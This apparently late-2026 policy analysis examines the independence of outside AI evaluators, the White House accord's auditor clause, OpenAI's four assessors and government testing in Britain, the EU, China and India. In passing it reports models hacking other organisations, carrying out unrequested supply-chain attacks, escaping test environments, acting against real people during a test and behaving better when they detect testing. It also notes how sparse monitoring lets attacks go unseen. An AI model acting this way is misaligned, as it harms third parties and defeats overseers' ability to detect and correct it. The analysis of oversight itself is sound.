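The critics objected to METR's ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement the administration was attacking that month. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another researcher had recently left Anthropic to work at METR. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei and that METR began inside a research centre Christiano led.

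METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The timing rebuts the most serious version of the charge, that the investigator was examining a company while the investigator's spouse helped run its parent foundation. Talks about the board seat could still have begun before the investigation ended.

METR's reply about funding is narrower than it sounds. The help companies give METR includes access to models and large amounts of free usage, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR has written that this help and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". A developer that disliked a report could withdraw the help without withdrawing any funding.

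METR's donors committed $71 million in six months. They include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, as well as funders close to effective altruism, such as Longview Philanthropy. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claims that some of METR's money comes indirectly from Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes his claim but does not verify it. Bass says Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit, and that this wealth helps fund foundations that support METR. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, says the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving.

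If Bass is right, METR's donors have more to give away when Anthropic's value rises. That is a remote conflict of interest, because it would influence a researcher only if they expected a favorable report to raise Anthropic's value and the donors to pass some of the gain on to METR. The donors could settle much of the argument by publishing what they own.

METR's defenders argue that such ties are unavoidable in a small field. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, says only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they examine. METR shares a research centre with some developers' staff and has disclosed that some of its own staff have close relationships with people at AI companies.

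This explains well why evaluators know people at the companies, but it doesn't justify every tie. A small-town judge knows many of the people who appear in court but still steps aside when one of them is a relative. METR recently adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs "required skills and potential bias". Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, points out that academics, civil society groups and government agencies can do some of the evaluation work.

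### From personal ties to unreliable findings

The critics mostly list METR's ties and leave readers to conclude that its findings are unreliable. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People at METR have ties to AI companies' staff and to effective altruism.
2. These ties give them a reason to prefer some findings to others.
3. That reason affects what they report.
4. Nobody else would notice and correct the error.

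METR concedes much of the first premise. The second is also plausible, but the two kinds of tie could bias an evaluator in different ways. A researcher with friends at Anthropic might go easy on the company, while one who believes AI may destroy humanity might exaggerate the danger of its models. Critics could combine these into the more specific charge that METR will describe Anthropic's models as frighteningly capable and the company as responsible.

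One could test that charge by comparing how METR treats different developers. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. The charge would look much stronger if METR excused conduct at Anthropic that it had criticised at OpenAI, and the facts didn't explain the difference.

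The third premise is the one that most needs evidence. The Blaze writes that METR's ties "create opportunities for evaluation bias" but does not identify a finding that METR got wrong. Better evidence would include:

- results that other testers repeatedly failed to reproduce with the same model and set-up;
- errors that mostly favoured one company or one view of AI;
- a draft that METR softened after a friend at the company complained;
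- an unfavourable result that METR left out.

One failure to reproduce a result would prove little, because a small difference in the prompt or the tools can change what a model does.

Whether the fourth premise is true depends on the finding. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer for its user. Combining the flaws with an attack that hijacks the model worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Engineers could check that finding by running the attack, regardless of who the testers' friends were.

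Outsiders can't check most of the Hugging Face investigation in this way because it relied on OpenAI's internal records. They have to trust the investigators' judgment, so personal ties matter more. Letting a second team examine the same records might improve reliability more than finding a first team with no personal ties to the industry.

### Limits of the tests themselves

An evaluator with no ties to anyone can still be wrong. The Hugging Face investigators initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material, though they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong,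 overconfident or hard to understand.

Developers often give testers little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power." He said the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

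Evaluators can refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Refusing protects an evaluator's reputation, but it didn't stop the model's release.

More time would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether a result holds outside the test setting, though he thinks some findings are very meaningful. Models can increasingly detect tests and may behave better as a result. Reuel adds that results become less accurate when testers examine many agents working together, because more things can vary.

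Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, says many tests also leave out questions a buyer would ask, such as how often a model writes insecure software. Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that two outside testers' set-ups had allowed its models to act beyond the intended boundaries.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Someone who tests only the finished model would be unlikely to learn, for example, that managers had ignored a warning.

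Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test the models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so Accenture's right to publish is unclear.

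Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The company was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the Accenture deal is not exclusive and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators.

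Choosing a large consulting firm avoids some of the complaints about METR but creates a bigger financial conflict of interest. Accenture already had a separate agreement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, so a harsh report could hurt sales of a product Accenture helps to market.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, a frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, while METR would probably meet all three. David Sacks questioned METR's independence for a different reason, its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, so an evaluator could easily satisfy the researchers but not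 him, or the reverse.

### The auditor clause in the White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside assessment, and an independent board committee that oversees all three.

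A company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" for the outside assessment. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" and reports to the board committee.

The quoted text does not define "independent" or specify who pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone may publish the results. The signatories did not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose an auditor whose independence its critics would dispute. Companies choose their financial auditors too, and pay them, but the law sets standards for those audits and regulators can punish auditors who do them badly.

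The phrase "as intended" also limits what an audit can show. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to check one in ten of its agents' actions. An auditor who confirms that it does has found the control operating as intended, even though most attacks could go unnoticed. A good auditor would point this out, but the clause does not clearly require it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the accord. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

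| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview | Two reports, with possible redactions | Mowshowitz; Mother Jones |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using trial and error | Records and versions of the model from that run | Not specified | Mowshowitz |
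| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Mowshowitz; Mother Jones |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Mother Jones; ITPro |

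Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-like access, but these terms fall well short of it. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she adds that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

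Apollo's publishing terms leave it more independent than a simple OpenAI veto would. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The rule for information from interviews is stricter. If an employee told Apollo that managers had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the assessment.

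Employees may also be reluctant to speak frankly to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals might reasonably make their former colleagues more cautious.

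Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Such a check is close to what the accord's auditor is meant to do. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working against the company, which partly meets the requirement. METR may assess OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, but in November METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope.

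### Whether the government relies on the findings

No federal agency is publicly known to have based a decision on the work of METR, Accenture or OpenAI's other assessors. Under the accord's auditor clause, reports go to a company's board, not to the government. A White House official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and needed to reach a consensus on what they wanted.

The government has therefore largely left the choice of evaluators to the developers. OpenAI chose METR two months after officials raised doubts about it, and there is no public sign that the White House objected.

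A state court may have to consider some of this evidence before a federal agency does. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The outside investigators' report on that attack could become evidence in the case, and OpenAI's lawyers could then question the investigators' methods and ties.

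## How other governments handle the same disputes

China, India, Israel, Britain and the European Union have each handled neutrality, military limits or testing differently from the United States.

### Official values in China

China's rules on the politics of AI models cover every generative AI service offered to the public, whether or not the state buys it. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Whereas Trump named an ideology that models should avoid, Article 4 of the Measures requires providers to uphold one, "core socialist values." It also bars them from generating content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image, and requires them to improve the accuracy and reliability of their output.

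Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard of February 2024 sets out how to do the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs a smaller set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. In another small set, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample.

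To pass, a Chinese chatbot has to answer the approved questions acceptably and refuse the forbidden ones, which presumably include questions about the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989. Because of the limit on refusals, it can't pass by avoiding politics, as a model might in some American tests of slant.

Officials then test the model themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the regulator's local offices were asking models from ByteDance, Alibaba and smaller companies long lists of questions, many about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. An employee of one company said the company failed the first time, received no clear explanation, and spent months adjusting its model.

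The Chinese standard has numerical pass marks, which Trump's order and the budget office's memo lack. But a pass mark is easier to set for agreement with the government than for neutrality, because the government can decide which answers are right.

### India's dispute with Google

India's dispute began in February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused him of policies that some experts characterised as fascist. It was more evasive when the user asked the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. This was in effect a small paired-prompt test, and the unequal treatment caused as much anger as the answer about Modi.

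Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior technology minister, said that Gemini had violated India's rules for online platforms and several provisions of its criminal law. Google replied that it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics.

On 1 March the technology ministry advised platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also said their models should not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. Startups and investors objected, and Chandrasekhar said the advice was meant for large platforms. Two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a version that asked for warning labels instead of permission. Meanwhile, Google had stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections, in India and elsewhere.

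Like Trump, Indian officials cited embarrassing answers as evidence of bias. But they threatened a company's public product, which the First Amendment would make difficult in the United States. Their approach was cruder than Trump's purchasing conditions but reached far more users, at least for a few weeks. Such pressure may also lead developers to restrict what their models answer. This was the easiest way for Google to satisfy an angry minister, but it does not make the remaining answers more balanced.

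### Military customers outside the United States

Israel's government appears to have ruled out restrictions by its suppliers in advance. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion with Google and Amazon for cloud computing, including AI tools. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, based partly on leaked finance ministry documents, that the contract forbids the two companies from suspending or restricting Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their terms of service.

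Google has said that ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive military or intelligence work. This may be compatible with Google having given up the right to cut ministries off, since a customer can still promise to follow a policy. The full contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell.

Microsoft, which is not part of Nimbus, kept more control over how its services were used. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had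 not looked at the customer's content. It might never have examined those records without the journalists' reporting.

Israel reportedly moved the data to another supplier. It is not publicly known to have excluded Microsoft from other government work or told its contractors to stop using the company's products. The comparison with the Pentagon is loose, because these contracts were mainly for cloud services and Microsoft was enforcing an existing policy, whereas Anthropic was negotiating. But Israel's reported demand in Nimbus resembles Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause. The US military is therefore probably not the only one that dislikes suppliers' limits, although the designation of the supplier looks much more specific to the United States.

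Britain saw the Pentagon dispute as an opportunity. Officials in its technology department drew up proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and list its shares in London as well as New York, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, which cites the Financial Times. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that the prime minister's office supported the proposals and that officials planned to present them to Dario Amodei during a visit in late May. Anthropic announced a London expansion in April. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) says the move could be a "political signal" to Washington, but a fast-growing company also has ordinary reasons to open a bigger office. There is no sign that Britain offered to accept Anthropic's military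 limits.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

The department that courted Anthropic also houses Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best-known government testing body outside the United States. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded it in November 2023. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. That funding evidently covers several years, because the Associated Press comparison of AISI with CAISI, which gets $10 million a year, implies that AISI gets about $80 million a year.

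AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI. Under voluntary agreements, it can test major developers' models before release, and its testers report what they find so the company can fix it. In spring 2026, they broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking advice from it. The testers do not learn how the companies trained the models.

Peter Kyle, the minister who renamed the institute in February 2025, said in a statement published by UK Parliament that its work does not centre on "freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". CAISI, by contrast, had a political assignment when it counted how often Chinese models repeated official narratives.

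AISI published several findings about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it released its results six days after Anthropic announced the model. AISI reported that Mythos had improved somewhat at short hacking exercises and a great deal at simulated multi-step attacks. On 15 April ministers cited this result in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), warning that models could now do work that once required rare expertise.

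OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks. A skilled person would need about 20 hours to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and recent models from both companies were much faster.

On 28 September AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks corrupt software that other people will install. According to The Next Web, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

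During a routine AISI cyber test, agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, explained in October why the model had behaved that way, and described how it had made its testing more secure.

AISI still keeps much of its work private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. In January a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute early access to their latest models. The government replied that it does not give "a running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI's published reports show that it can criticise the companies in public, but readers cannot tell from them how often it chooses to withhold criticism.

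### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK's AISI. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. That doesn't fully explain the decision, because AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 when it was also restricted to selected American organisations, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

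Three weeks later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was reportedly one of the officials who had told CAISI to stop publishing.

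Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes an American official as saying that the White House wanted to secure the country's own systems first and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The claim is consistent with the exclusive American preview in Trump's June order, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* had already pointed out. It is harder to reconcile with AISI's testing of Mythos and Fable before their release, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and of GPT-6 Astra as well. American agencies may have seen those models first, in which case the policy already existed but had never delayed British testing for long.

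Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that some people in Britain feared only Washington would review frontier models. British ministers lobbied both the companies and the American government. On 12 October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that Britain had kept its access to the models. He credited talks at the United Nations and a gathering of developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the outcome as a reversal by Washington.

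Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, counted from the first news report of the request to the first report of the reversal, so the real gap may have been longer, particularly for Anthropic's models. Narayan named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon among the models AISI was testing. He was confident about future access but said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on another country's technology, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

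British members of parliament want a firmer basis for testing. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of legal power to access a model or halt its deployment. The committee recommended a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could order independent checks and pause dangerous training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

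There is a good argument for separating testing from regulation, because an engineer at OpenAI will probably speak more freely to a tester who helps fix a flaw than to one who can shut the product down. But the engineer would still be somewhat cautious, expecting AISI to pass serious findings to the regulator. A British law would also have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then launch it elsewhere first.

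### The European Commission's legal powers

The European Union already regulates testing by law. Its AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office usually begins with a request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

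The Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 members, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a $65 billion turnover, 3% would be nearly $2 billion.

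The Commission may appoint relevant experts to do the evaluation, but they must be independent of any AI developer. This rule would clearly exclude a researcher whose salary comes from Anthropic. It is less clear whether it would exclude an evaluator such as METR, which accepts free use of companies' models but no payment. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company picks its own auditor.

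The Commission sent its first requests in late August. One set concerned safety and security, including how developers use outside experts and monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though they included makers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' escapes from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Developers must report serious incidents, and officials said in the summer that both companies had told them about particular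 incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Yet Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, and they can't report incidents they don't know about.

The Commission is not yet publicly known to have evaluated a model under Article 92. Before its powers took effect, it had to ask developers for access, as Britain does, but it had less success than Britain. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access to the model, while OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

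### Relations, legal powers or place in government

These cases offer some evidence on why developers accept government testers, and on why governments publish or heed what the testers find.

| Testing body | Power to demand a model | Place in government | What happened in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | None | Technology department | Early access to several leading models, with an interruption in September | Cavanaugh and Camilleri |
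| AI Office (EU) | Yes, since August | Part of the regulator | Answers to its questions, but no known evaluation | Mondaq; ECO |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Approval before public launch | The regulator, which also censors the internet | No public results | Interim Measures |
| CAISI (United States) | None of its own | Commerce Department, with an informal line to the White House | Access continued, but publication stopped | ABC News |

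Good relations with developers help a government get access to their models. AISI got Mythos Preview by agreement when the Commission could not. It also seems to have kept developers' trust after publishing unflattering results, since Google, at least, gave it a new model within weeks of the Astra report. But Anthropic left AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 at the US government's request, even though Britain was on excellent terms with the company and had recently tried to attract more of its business.

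Legal powers can get a government access to a model even when its relations with the developer are poor. A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to let officials test it, even if it doesn't trust them. The European evidence is weaker, because binding requests have so far produced documents rather than a model to test. The American evidence is mixed, because CAISI can't compel anyone but reviewed Claude Fable 5's safeguards while the Commerce Department's export controls were in force. A tester with no powers of its own may still benefit from those of the department it belongs to.

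A testing body's place in government seems to affect what happens to its findings more than it affects its access, but formal structure explains little even about the findings. AISI and CAISI both belong to departments that also promote the AI industry, yet AISI was publishing in the autumn and CAISI was not. The more obvious difference is that the White House intervened in CAISI's work, while British ministers used AISI's results in public. In December, after a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department and a letter from AISI, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to push for major safeguards, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

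Britain and the United States also treated links with Anthropic differently. Ian Hogarth, who chairs Britain's AISI, was an early investor in the company and sold his stake after joining the institute. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI, the American counterpart, because he had worked at Anthropic. A stake is easier to give up than a past job, but Britain treated Hogarth's link as an ordinary conflict of interest that he could remove.

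The British case suggests another explanation, that access depends on the government of the country where the developers are based. Washington could interrupt AISI's testing with a request, and Britain got the testing restored partly by lobbying Washington. No other government in these examples could interrupt CAISI's testing in the same way, because CAISI mainly tests American models.

Four testing bodies are too few to settle the question. They differ in budget, law and politics, so any of these could explain the results. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, Britain has lost access only once, and the Chinese officials were largely testing for obedience. The developers that matter most to the other three bodies are mostly American, so it is impossible to tell how AISI would fare with a leading developer based in Britain.

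A direct conflict between Brussels and Washington would give a better indication of whether a legal power to test models can prevail over the wishes of a developer's home government. Suppose Anthropic sells a new model to a bank in Frankfurt and the Commission demands access to it under Article 92. If the Commerce Department then required an export licence before any foreign official could use the model, as it did for Fable 5 in June, Anthropic would have to choose between risking a European fine and risking an American penalty.
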